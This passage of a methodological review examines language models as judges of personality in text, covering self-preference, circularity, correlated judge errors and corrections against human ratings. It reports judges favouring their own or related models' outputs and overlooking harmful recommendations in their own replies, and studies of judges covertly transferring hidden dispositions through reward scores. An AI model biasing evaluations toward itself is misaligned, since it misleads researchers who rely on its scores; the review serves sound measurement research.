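
perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each token)

If a judge gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4. If familiarity fully explained the bias, a judge would treat its own text and other models' text alike whenever their perplexity was similar. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity. On code, judges still passed their own failing work 1.48 times as often as other models' failing work, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. On medical conversations the ratio was 1.03, but these judges had already shown little self-preference there. Too few of the judges' own texts had high perplexity to test the rest of the range.

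The third explanation is shared style. Chen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both replies in each pair in the same "attractive" style. This reduced the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. The experiment shows that much of the bias depends on wording, although it doesn't separate the three explanations, because rewriting also makes a text harder to recognise and changes its perplexity. The method is unsuitable for judging personality, because giving both replies the same style removes the traits that the judge is supposed to rate.

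### What authorship labels do

Telling a judge that it wrote a text can change the score, even if it didn't write it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one from another model. They then showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them scored selections labelled as their own higher than they had without labels, and scored those labelled as someone else's lower.

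When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their medical questions and showed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. One possible reason is that a judge may not identify its own model's name as its own. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 had not been released yet and so wasn't real. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models given a false identity favoured it over their true one.

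Trait studies can avoid this problem by hiding authorship. Asking a model to write a reply and then rate it in the same conversation in effect labels the reply as the judge's own. Presenting the reply in a new conversation, without naming an author, removes that cue.

### What self-preference could mean for a trait

Like leniency, self-preference has no single direction for traits. Suppose other judges, after allowing for severity, rate a model's text 4.4 out of 5 for agreeableness and 1.6 for neuroticism. The model's own judge could err in several ways:

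| Ratings of the same text | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Other judges | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Own judge, if it flatters its model | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Own judge, if its model's manner seems normal to it | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Own judge, if it sees more of every trait in its model's text | 4.7 | 1.9 |

A judge that treats constant cheerfulness as normal might hardly notice it and rate its own model as less agreeable than other judges do. A judge that flatters its own model would rate it as more agreeable than they do. In both cases, the differences for the two traits average to zero, so reporting only the average would hide the bias. A researcher therefore needs to report self-preference separately for each trait, including its sign.

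Studies of quality judgments partly support the flattery pattern. Some of the medical criteria that Pombal and colleagues used described faults, such as a harmful recommendation, and judges were especially likely to overlook these in their own replies. Self-preference was also stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. Communication is closer to personality, so trait judges may be prone to the same bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, models mostly paired positive words with their own names.

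But this bias can raise some scores and lower others. Chae and colleagues also had models rate research proposals from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its novelty score by 0.24 points and lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. If personality ratings follow the same pattern, a judge could make its own model look more imaginative and less practical.

There appears to be no direct test of self-preference in personality ratings. Contreras comes closest, but no judge rated its own provider's models, so the data can't show whether the judges would have favoured them. Testing this would take only 1,000 more sets of ratings, one for each reply from the ten models that share a provider with a judge. Comparing these with the existing human ratings could show whether a judge's ratings of its own provider's models were closer to people's ratings than the other judges' were.

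### Using a judge from another provider

The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different company, as in the studies by Contreras and by Nagao and colleagues. Choosing a different model from the same company is not enough. In the medical study, each company supplied two models, and judges ranked their company's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. Together with the 1.22-place advantage for a judge's own answers, this implies that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other companies did, and answers from their company's other model about 1.2 places higher.

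Judges do not always favour models from their own family. In the medical conversations that Pombal and colleagues studied, Gemma 3 4B overrated Gemma 3 12B by 8.5 points out of 100, but GPT-5 slightly underrated OpenAI's open model, GPT-oss-120B.

Models from different companies can also be closely related, because developers often build on other companies' open models or train on their output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges of text about images, including four built on Qwen models. When each of these four judged text from the other three, it favoured the related model in nine of the 12 pairings. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges can favour models trained on text the judges generated, as do Pombal and colleagues. Researchers should therefore check what the judge and the rated model were built from, as far as developers disclose it.

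Excluding judges from rating their own models can introduce another error. In the example with judges A, B and C, model A's reply averages 5 and model D's averages 4 when all three judges rate both. If judge A can't rate its own model, that reply's average falls to 4.5, and its lead over D halves. The lead shrinks because the reply lost its most lenient judge, even though no judge was biased towards its own model. If different judges rate different models, the researcher has to adjust for each judge's severity before comparing averages.

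Using a judge from another provider also doesn't remove biases that all the models share. These biases could explain why the judges in Contreras matched the models' self-reported responsiveness more closely than people did.

Comparing a judge's scores with people's scores separately for each model family can reveal favouritism, whatever its cause. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three people rate a sample of texts that a judge had also scored, without knowing which model had produced each one. For text produced with GPT models, the judge's average was 3.85 and the people's was 3.52. For Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge scored both families higher than people did, but the gap was 0.17 points larger for GPT. A trait study could make the same comparison for each trait, and a difference of that size would matter if the models' scores were only a few tenths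 of a point apart.

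## Circularity when models write and grade personality

Even a judge without self-preference can agree with the intended trait level for the wrong reason. Circularity is agreement that arises because the writer, the judge or the trait description share a source, which means the agreement is not independent evidence. Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer questions about trains conscientiously, and a judge gives the replies high scores. Any of these four routes could produce the scores, even if human readers would not find the replies conscientious:

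| Route | What happens | In the train example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-grading | The same model writes and grades | The judge sees its own usual manner as careful |
| Shared stereotypes | Different models have the same idea of a trait | The writer adds bullet points to seem conscientious, and another company's judge takes them as a sign of conscientiousness |
| Shared wording | The rubric repeats the prompt that induced the trait | The prompt asks for "organised" replies, and the rubric rewards "organised" replies |
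| Automated validation | Researchers check one automated measure against another | The judge's scores match the writer's self-report, so the researcher trusts both |

Self-grading brings in the self-preference described in the previous section. The other three routes stay open when the researcher changes the judge.

### Stereotypes that models share

Suppose a model writes 100 replies, half of them under an instruction to be conscientious, and responds to the instruction only by adding bullet points. A judge that associates bullet points with conscientiousness will correctly identify which replies were written under the instruction, even if none of them does anything conscientious, such as pointing out a tight connection in a travel itinerary. A second judge with the same association will confirm the result.

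Research on other tasks suggests that models share many such habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the wrong ones were equally tempting, they would match by chance only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two answers was better, errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one.

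Rao and Callison-Burch found that different kinds of judge make similar errors. Language models and cheaper classifiers agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible reasons include shared training, an overly literal reading of the rubric and a tendency to avoid top scores, but the data don't show which of these are responsible.

None of these studies measured personality. The closest evidence on traits comes from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, which compared two maps of how hundreds of traits relate to one another, one from people's ratings of fictional characters and one from the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B. The maps correlated at .77, so traits that go together in people's ratings mostly go together in this model too.

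Whether a shared stereotype is an error therefore depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. If readers also take bullet points as a sign of conscientiousness, a judge that does so describes perceived personality correctly. It would still be wrong about the lasting character of a person who likes bullet points but isn't conscientious.

### A rubric written from the same description

The steering study by Feng and colleagues shows how shared wording arises. A language model received a description of each trait and used it to write the prompts that induced the trait, the test questions and the scoring rubric. The description of "careless" covers people who are spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation. If the prompts and the rubric both follow this description, a reply that cheerfully improvises a travel plan will get a high carelessness score, although many readers would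 call it relaxed.

To rule out bias in a single judge, Feng and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same replies. Across ten traits and four steering strengths, the three judges' average scores never differed by more than 3.4 points out of 100. This is good evidence against self-grading bias. However, all three judges used the same rubric, as did the human experts whose ratings correlated .91 with the main judge's. Their agreement shows that people and models apply the rubric similarly, but not whether the rubric describes carelessness well.

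A researcher can test for this problem with a second rubric, written by someone who has not seen the inducing prompts and based on a different source, such as a published questionnaire. If the steered replies score 90 on the original rubric and 60 on the new one, much of the original result depended on the first rubric's wording.

### Life stories written from real profiles

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) tested whether models can express a personality in a text and then identify it from that text. The study used data from 290 people who had completed the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, which measures six traits: honesty-humility (sincerity, fairness and modesty), emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

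Claude Opus 4.6 used each person's answers, nine other scales and some biographical details to write a character description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played the character in a 24-question life story interview of about 8,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and scored the character on the same 60 items.

These scores correlated .750 on average with the real people's answers (95% interval .730 to .768). The correlations ranged from .68 for conscientiousness to .83 for extraversion. The table compares this with results for other texts, including recordings of the same people talking in pairs for about three minutes.

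| Text | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|
| Character descriptions written from the answers | .88 |
| Life stories written from the descriptions | .75 |
| Human writing and interviews in four earlier studies | .37 to .53 |
| Real conversations by the same people | .05 to .42, depending on the trait |

A correlation of .75 puts about 77% of random pairs in the right order, by the formula for ordering two people. The correlations from real conversations would order between 51% and 64% of pairs correctly.

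The stories do better because the model that wrote them was given the participant's answers. Suppose a participant agrees with a statement about worrying over small things. Claude Opus writes that the character lies awake after minor mistakes, GPT-4.1 invents a sleepless night before an exam, and Claude Sonnet gives the character a high score for worry. The models have passed the answer on accurately, but none has detected worry in anything the participant said or did. The participant's own life story might not mention worry. The .75 therefore measures how well models encode a profile in text and decode it. Wigler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their result is not directly comparable with results from human writing.

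The researchers also describe .75 as 85% of the "human ceiling", the correlation of about .89 between people's answers on two occasions 13 days apart. That is an odd ceiling for this test, because the models worked from one set of answers and the researchers compared the scores with the same set. A perfect chain of models would have reached a correlation of 1.

### Stories written without a profile

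Wigler and colleagues also had models with no assigned personality write life stories. Claude Sonnet's scores for two of these models appear below, next to people's average self-reports.

| Trait | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 3.43 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Emotionality | 3.29 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Extraversion | 3.23 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Agreeableness | 3.29 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
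| Conscientiousness | 3.69 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Openness | 3.69 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

When given no personality to portray, both models produced characters that Claude Sonnet scored as unusually honest, organised, open and calm. GPT-4.1's characters, for example, scored 4.4 on honesty-humility. This default makes dishonest or disorganised people harder to convey in a story. Some of the flattering bias entered earlier, in Claude Opus's descriptions, which made people seem about half a point more honest and modest than their own answers did.

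It is unclear how much of the default comes from the stories and how much from the judge. Two judges' biases correlated at .994 across the traits. Wigler and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from training that the models share, not from the quirks of one judge. But two accurate judges would also agree this closely if the characters really were honest and calm. Only human readers could tell a shared stereotype from a correct reading, but the study used models for all its ratings.

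### The case that the signal is real

Wigler and colleagues make a good case that the stories contain information about personality. Their strongest evidence is a matching test. Gemini 3 Flash removed the biographical details from the character descriptions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked that none remained. Three models then matched each story to one of five descriptions, with 20% accuracy expected by chance. Over 870 trials, accuracy was 79.4% for Claude Haiku, 79.0% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 95.2% for Gemini.

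Gemini's lead of about 16 points probably comes from its role in preparing the descriptions, and illustrates how much a shared source can add. Grok gives the cleanest result because it didn't help prepare them. Its 79% shows that the stories can't be matched only through names, jobs or places. Shared wording could still contribute, since each story and its description come from the same character prompt.

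The researchers also checked whether the stories repeated the questionnaire. For each pair of sentences, they divided the number of words in common by the number of different words in the two sentences together. In about 2.3 million words of text, no story sentence scored above .7 against any questionnaire item. This rules out near-copies but not paraphrases. If an item read "I make plans well in advance", the sentence "I always plan far ahead" would score only .10, because the two share one word out of ten. The researchers also compared the stories only with the questionnaire, not with the prompts that GPT-4.1 had followed.

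Self-grading can't explain the result. When Gemini 3 Flash scored GPT-4.1's stories, the descriptions, stories and scores each came from a different company's model, and the correlation was still .728. Other models could recover the traits from the stories of all ten story writers, with average correlations from .64 to .74. Memorised data is also an unlikely explanation, because OLMo, an open model whose training data does not include these participants' profiles, reached a correlation of .611 as a judge.

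The evidence that the stories resemble the participants' real behaviour is weaker. Models rated ten features, such as warmth and humour, in both the stories and the conversations of 248 participants. The correlations between the two sets of ratings averaged .18, and the highest was .27, for vulnerability. Wigler and colleagues report nine of the ten as significant, but only five meet the stricter threshold they set to allow for ten tests. Vulnerability in the stories correlated .74 with the participants' questionnaire scores for emotionality. The models wrote emotionality into the stories far more plainly than it appeared in the real conversations.

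One finding goes beyond average levels. The models wrote stories that moved more between positive and negative sections for participants with higher emotionality (r = .30), and these participants' own conversations also varied more from partner to partner (r = .17). The writing models seem to have learned something true about how emotional people talk, although models again rated both the stories and the conversations.

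### Self-reports that match judges but not people

Automated validation can mislead even when each measure looks sound. As the first section noted, the models' self-reported responsiveness in Contreras correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, although the judges' and people's ratings correlated .59 with each other.

Noise could make .18 too low, so Contreras compared the three correlations with what a single underlying quality would allow. Suppose responsiveness is one quality, and each measure reflects it with some independent error. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the correlations of the self-reports, the judges' ratings and people's ratings with that quality, none of them negative. Two measures can then be related only through the quality, so their correlation is the product of their letters:

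self-report and judges = *a* × *b*
judges and people = *b* × *c*
self-report and people = *a* × *c*

Multiplying the first two gives *a* × *b*² × *c*. No correlation can exceed 1, so *b*² can't either, and the product can't be larger than *a* × *c*. This sets a lower bound:

self-report and people ≥ (self-report and judges) × (judges and people)

For responsiveness, the observed correlation of .18 is below the bound of .53 × .59 = .31 (.32 with unrounded figures). To fit all three correlations, *b*² would have to be .31 ÷ .18, or about 1.7, which is impossible. Random noise in people's ratings doesn't explain the gap, because it lowers *c*, which appears on both sides of the inequality. If the figures were exact, the judges and the self-reports would have to share something that people's ratings lack.

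With only 25 models, the estimates are imprecise. The gap between the observed correlation and the bound is −.14, with a 95% interval from −.36 to .07, so the violation is not statistically significant. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gives a p-value of .042, but this would not survive a correction for testing five traits. An earlier version of the analysis formally rejected the single-quality explanation, but it had failed to reverse the items that run in the opposite direction, including 11 of the 29 for responsiveness. The result weakened once Contreras fixed this. If the estimate stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 60 models.

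Length, formatting and exclamation marks do not explain the pattern. After controlling for them, the correlation between self-reports and judges rose to .67, while the one between self-reports and people was .30. Contreras suggests that training gives models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. Automated validation would conceal such a shared stereotype. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but relying on agreement between two automated measures is risky even if it is wrong.

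### When the judge's scores become a training reward

Researchers also use judges to train models by rewarding replies that score well, so the models learn whatever raises the score. In the earlier invented example, a warm tone added 0.4 points to a judge's conscientiousness score. A model trained on that score could learn to sound warmer as well as to plan better, and the same judge would score both changes as gains in conscientiousness.

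Experiments show that a judge can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the text it scores. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote sequences of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal. The researchers calculated which sequences this prompt made more probable and trained the neutral model to prefer them. Compared with a model trained on the reversed preferences, it favoured the judge's animal more strongly on 96% of test questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, close to the 50% expected by chance.

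Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that traits can pass from a judge to the model being trained through scores alone. Small models with one to two billion parameters wrote lists of invented words or numbers, eight attempts at a time. The judge was the same model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal, and tested whether the two trained models' preferences had moved apart.

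Kim and Choi detected a transfer in 18 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, always in the direction of the judges' preferences. The shifts were small. For example, a shift of .035 on the study's scale changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. They did not detect a transfer in the other 28, but this doesn't prove that there was none.

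To find the cause, they split each score into a part that the two judges shared and a part that differed:

reward = shared part + α × differing part

The shared part is the average of the two judges' scores. The differing part is half the gap between them, positive when the run's own judge gave the higher score. If an elephant-loving judge gives a list −30 and a tiger-loving judge gives it −32, the shared part is −31 and the differing part is 1 for the elephant run. Setting α to 1 restores the original −30, and setting it to 0 gives both runs −31. In the two combinations tested this way, the transfer disappeared when α was 0, although training still changed the models as much overall. The differing part accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

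Similar experiments used judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. By the end of training, preferences had shifted in six of 12 combinations, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. Rudeness and harshness also affected how likely the models were to describe themselves as rude or harsh, but the resulting choices changed by at most about one percentage point.

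These results apply only indirectly to trait judges, which usually write a score according to a rubric. When Magistrali and colleagues had a prompted judge state its preferences in text, the method failed for all three animals, scoring 0% to 34% on the comparison where chance is 50%. A judge trained to have the preference did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. Neither study used a personality rubric or a large model. For now, the ordinary problem of rewarding a judge's mistakes is probably the greater risk.

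Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model with eight billion parameters. They suggest that, before training, researchers score a batch of the model's own attempts and test whether the judge's disposition favours those that would push the model towards that disposition. In the experiments with dispositions, the three combinations with the weakest match showed no transfer.

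### Which replies close which routes

Researchers usually respond to concerns about circularity by using a judge model from another provider, a human check or a measure that needs no rater. Each method addresses a different way circularity can arise.

| Reply | Self-grading | Shared stereotypes | Shared wording | Automated validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another provider | Yes | No | No | No |
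| People using the judge's rubric | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| People using a separately written description | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater-free measure, such as a word count | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

Using a judge from another provider is the easiest response to circularity and is worth doing in every study, but it is also the narrowest because it addresses only self-grading. Near-identical scores from several companies' judges add little to answer other concerns.

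Human ratings remove the most sources of circularity, provided that the raters work independently of the models. They should not see the judge's scores, the intended trait level or the prompt that induced the trait. Giving raters a plain description of the trait also works better than giving them the judge's rubric if the aim is to find out what ordinary readers perceive. Human ratings measure only how a text comes across, so claims about real people also need behavioural evidence, such as the daily behaviour that Wright and colleagues used.

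Rater-free measures such as word counts are useful because they don't depend on a judge's opinion of the text. In Contreras, for example, models' self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words they wrote, a result that is hard to attribute to rater bias. But the choice of what to count can reintroduce the stereotype. Counting bullet points to measure conscientiousness would give high scores to the same empty formatting that misled the judge.

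A count is also an automated measure. Contreras found that judges' verbosity ratings closely matched word count, while people's ratings matched it less closely. Without the people's ratings, the judges' match would have looked like excellent validation. Responsiveness has no obvious count, since neither people's nor judges' ratings of it were related to formatting or exclamation marks. For a trait like this, a researcher has to ask people.

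## Panels of judges and correction against human ratings

Researchers often average the scores of a panel of several judges. Suppose human readers would give a reply 3 out of 5 for agreeableness, and three judges give it 3.9, 3.4 and 3.2, for an average of 3.5. If every judge tends to score such replies half a point too high, adding more judges will tend to keep the average near 3.5 instead of moving it toward 3, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between judges. Researchers need human ratings to find the errors that the judges share.

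### The effective number of judges

The benefit of a panel depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate:

effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would produce an average as precise as the panel's. Ten judges count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. Adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1 ÷ ρ. The formula leaves out any constant error, such as the half point above.

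Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. The errors correlated .391 on average:

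9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .391) = 9 ÷ 4.13 = 2.18

Five such judges would be equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and an unlimited number to 2.56. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

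Some pairs were ambiguous, so judges may have shared a defensible reading that most people didn't choose. This explains only part of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

The effective number could be higher or lower for personality ratings. To calculate it, a researcher subtracts the average human rating of each text from each judge's score and correlates the differences. The human averages need to be reliable, because any noise in them becomes part of every judge's measured error. Suppose two judges' own errors are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, and the noise in the human average has a variance of 0.5. The measured errors will correlate at 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = .33, so the judges will wrongly appear to share mistakes. Kohli's 100 labels per item largely avoid this problem, but three ratings per reply would not.

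A high effective number of judges also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that guesses makes errors that are largely independent of the other judges' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared panels on 400 pairs of replies where the better reply was known. The majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, although their effective number was only 1.41. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models made a panel of 11 with an effective number of 3.83, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time.

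Shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. In the same study, ten judges voted on samples of 100 pairs. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did so in 52%. A researcher who scores 100 replies with ten judges should therefore average the ten scores for each reply, then calculate the uncertainty from the 100 averages.

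### Repeated calls, personas and model families

Repeated calls to one judge, discussed in the second section, remove only the randomness in its answers, which may be small. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, had 34 models rate 12 fictional students three times each on how likeable and approachable they seemed. The average reliability of a single run was already .965.

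A second kind of panel gives one model several roles. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) describes a system that combines the findings of agents specialising in signs of a high, neutral or low trait level. The roles can direct agents to different evidence, but every agent still has the underlying model's stereotypes.

Using several model families can also even out differences in severity. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, the models' average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. Averaging across a panel makes the result depend much less on the choice of any one model. But the families shared a tendency to exaggerate the contrasts between characters, which averaging did not correct. When 14 of the models and 198 people rated six shorter profiles, the two sets of averages correlated at about .98, but in one version of the profiles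 the models put the attractive and unattractive characters 4.01 points apart, compared with 2.78 for people.

Agreement within a panel also depends on the texts. In *Stable Personas* (2026), judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated ADHD symptoms in texts by models playing people with different symptom levels, with an intraclass correlation of .90. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a similar panel reached .87 in scripted conditions and .72 in unscripted ones. *Stable Personas* also compares the panel with five psychologists on 20 texts. The two groups' averages agreed at .95, but the 95% interval ran from .57 to .99 because there were so few texts.

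### Observers who talk with the subject

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi had panels of personas rate 100 simulated subjects on the Big Five. They gave each subject a level from 1 to 6 on every trait, using adjectives such as "timid" and "silent". Each subject had 15 observers: five friends, five relatives and five colleagues. The observers had a name, an age, a gender and a relationship with the subject, but no assigned personality. Each one talked with the subject in five everyday scenarios, then answered a 50-item questionnaire about them. GPT-4o played both the subjects and the observers in the main experiment.

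The observers' average scores generally matched the assigned levels better with more observers, but the gains levelled off at five to seven. With that many observers, the rank correlation was about .85 for every trait except openness, which stayed at about .6.

The observers had different conversations, so each new observer also added five new scenes. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from seeing the subject in more situations, and the result doesn't show that a trait judge needs five to seven personas. Giving one judge all the conversations would show how much the separate observers add. Also, it was agreement with the assigned levels that levelled off, and agreement with human readers might not do so in the same way.

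For comparison, 16 people each read five of the conversations and filled in the same questionnaire about the subject. Huang and Hadfi also repeated the experiment with two other models. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings.

| Trait | Self-report, GPT-4o | Observers, GPT-4o | Observers, Qwen2.5 | Observers, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.25 | .48 | .55 | .44 |
| Conscientiousness | .47 | .43 | .61 | .45 |
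| Extraversion | .79 | .76 | .90 | .60 |
| Agreeableness | .63 | .85 | .80 | .78 |
| Neuroticism | .22 | .42 | .25 | .59 |

With only 16 human ratings, the 95% interval is about .61 to .95 for GPT-4o's agreeableness scores and about −.02 to .79 for its openness scores. The results support the observers on agreeableness and extraversion but leave the other traits uncertain.

Because one model played every part, all 15 observers could misread a subject in the same way. That could explain the gap between observed and self-reported agreeableness mentioned in the section on severity, which was still 0.91 points after averaging. But the human ratings suggest that the self-reports were further off. They differed from the observers' agreeableness ratings by 0.47 points on average and from the self-reports by 1.19. For example, one subject, Ethan, was instructed to be very disagreeable but gave a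 colleague bland, cooperative advice. Ethan's self-report was 1.7, and the observers' average was 3.0.

### Correcting an average score

A small set of human ratings can also correct a judge's results. The simplest method is to add the average difference between human and judge scores:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all texts + average of (human score − judge's score) on the human-rated sample

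Suppose a judge scores 2,000 replies and gives them an average of 3.9 for agreeableness. People rate another 100 replies from the same source and average 3.4, while the judge averages 3.8 on those 100. The judge scores 0.4 higher than people on average, so subtracting 0.4 from 3.9 gives a corrected mean of 3.5. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this method and several refinements. The arithmetic resembles the anchor correction for severity, but the aim is an accurate group average with a valid margin of error, and individual scores can still be wrong. A panel's average can replace the single judge's score.

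The margin of error has two sources:

standard error = √(variance of judge's scores ÷ number of judged texts + variance of differences ÷ number of human-rated texts)

If the standard deviation is 0.8 for the judge's scores and 0.7 for the differences, the standard error is √(0.64 ÷ 2,000 + 0.49 ÷ 100) = 0.072, and the 95% interval is 3.5 ± 0.14. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human ratings, so having the judge score 20,000 more replies would barely narrow the interval.

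If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, using them alone would give 3.4 ± 0.18, so the judge helps here. A poor judge can make the estimate worse. A weight, λ, prevents this, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains:

corrected mean = human mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean on all texts − judge's mean on the sample)

With λ = 1, the estimate is the same as before, 3.4 + (3.9 − 3.8) = 3.5. With λ = 0, it uses only the human ratings. When the judge has scored a very large number of texts, the best λ gives an estimate whose variance is 1 − *r*² times that of the human-only estimate, where *r* is the correlation between judge and human scores.

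In Contreras, the single-reply correlation for guardedness was *r* = .60, so using the judges would reduce the variance as much as having people rate 56% more replies. For deference, *r* was .14, and the reduction would match that from only 2% more replies. If λ were fixed at 1 and the judges' scores were as spread out as the human ratings, using the deference judges would instead increase the variance by 72%.

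### Correcting a rate

Researchers sometimes report a rate instead, such as the share of replies that sound anxious. A judge can then make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of truly anxious replies that it labels anxious, and its specificity is the share of the other replies that it correctly leaves unlabelled. "Truly" here means according to human readers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

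corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 25% of replies anxious, with a sensitivity of .85 and a specificity of .90. The corrected rate is (.25 + .90 − 1) ÷ (.85 + .90 − 1) = .15 ÷ .75 = 20%. If 200 of 1,000 replies are anxious, the judge correctly labels 170 of them and wrongly labels 80 of the other 800, for a total of 250, or 25%.

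This judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 40% and too low when it is above 40%. If a change to a model raised the true rate from 20% to 60%, the raw rate would rise only from 25% to 55%.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − θ)² × *s₀*(1 − *s₀*) ÷ *m₀* + θ² × *s₁*(1 − *s₁*) ÷ *m₁*] ÷ (*s₁* + *s₀* − 1)²

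Here *p* is the judged rate among *n* texts, θ is the corrected rate, and *s₁* and *s₀* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People labelled *m₁* sample texts as having the trait and *m₀* as lacking it. In the table below, the true rate is 20%, the judge rates 2,000 replies, and both people and the judge label another 200 random replies. The last three columns give 95% margins of error in percentage points.

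| Sensitivity and specificity | Judged rate | Corrected with sensitivity and specificity | Corrected with the best λ | People's 200 labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 and .95 | 23% | ±3.9 | ±3.2 | ±5.5 |
| .85 and .90 | 25% | ±6.3 | ±4.2 | ±5.5 |
| .65 and .70 | 37% | ±19.3 | ±5.3 | ±5.5 |

The judge in the middle row is fairly accurate, yet correcting its rate with sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise answer than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on people's choices between chatbot replies. The middle-row judge's raw rate of 25% would have a margin of only ±1.9 points, but its interval would miss the true rate of 20%.

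The weighted correction does better in every row, but it requires a human sample with the same mix of texts as the full set. Suppose people instead label a sample in which 50% of the texts are anxious, and the judge finds 47.5%. The simple difference correction then adds 2.5 points and turns 25% into 27.5%, further from the truth. The sensitivity and specificity correction still gives 20%, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, so it is the better choice for reusing a labelled set with a different mix.

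### Choosing the human sample

The safest sample is a random draw from the texts the study reports on. Extreme pairs like those in the steering checks would make the judge's error rates look too low, because they leave out borderline texts.

If high scores are rare, a researcher can sample more of them but must weight each score group by its share of all the judge's scores. For example, 80% of a judge's scores might be low, 15% middling and 5% high, with average human-minus-judge differences of −0.1, −0.3 and −0.9. The right correction is .80 × −0.1 + .15 × −0.3 + .05 × −0.9 = −0.17. An unweighted average of the three groups would give −0.43.

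A comparison of models needs a separate sample of human ratings for each model. Suppose a judge gives model A 3.9 for agreeableness and model B 3.7, but overrates A by 0.4 and is right about B. The corrected scores are 3.5 and 3.7, so B is more agreeable. If the researcher pooled the samples and subtracted the average error of 0.2 from both scores, A would still score higher.

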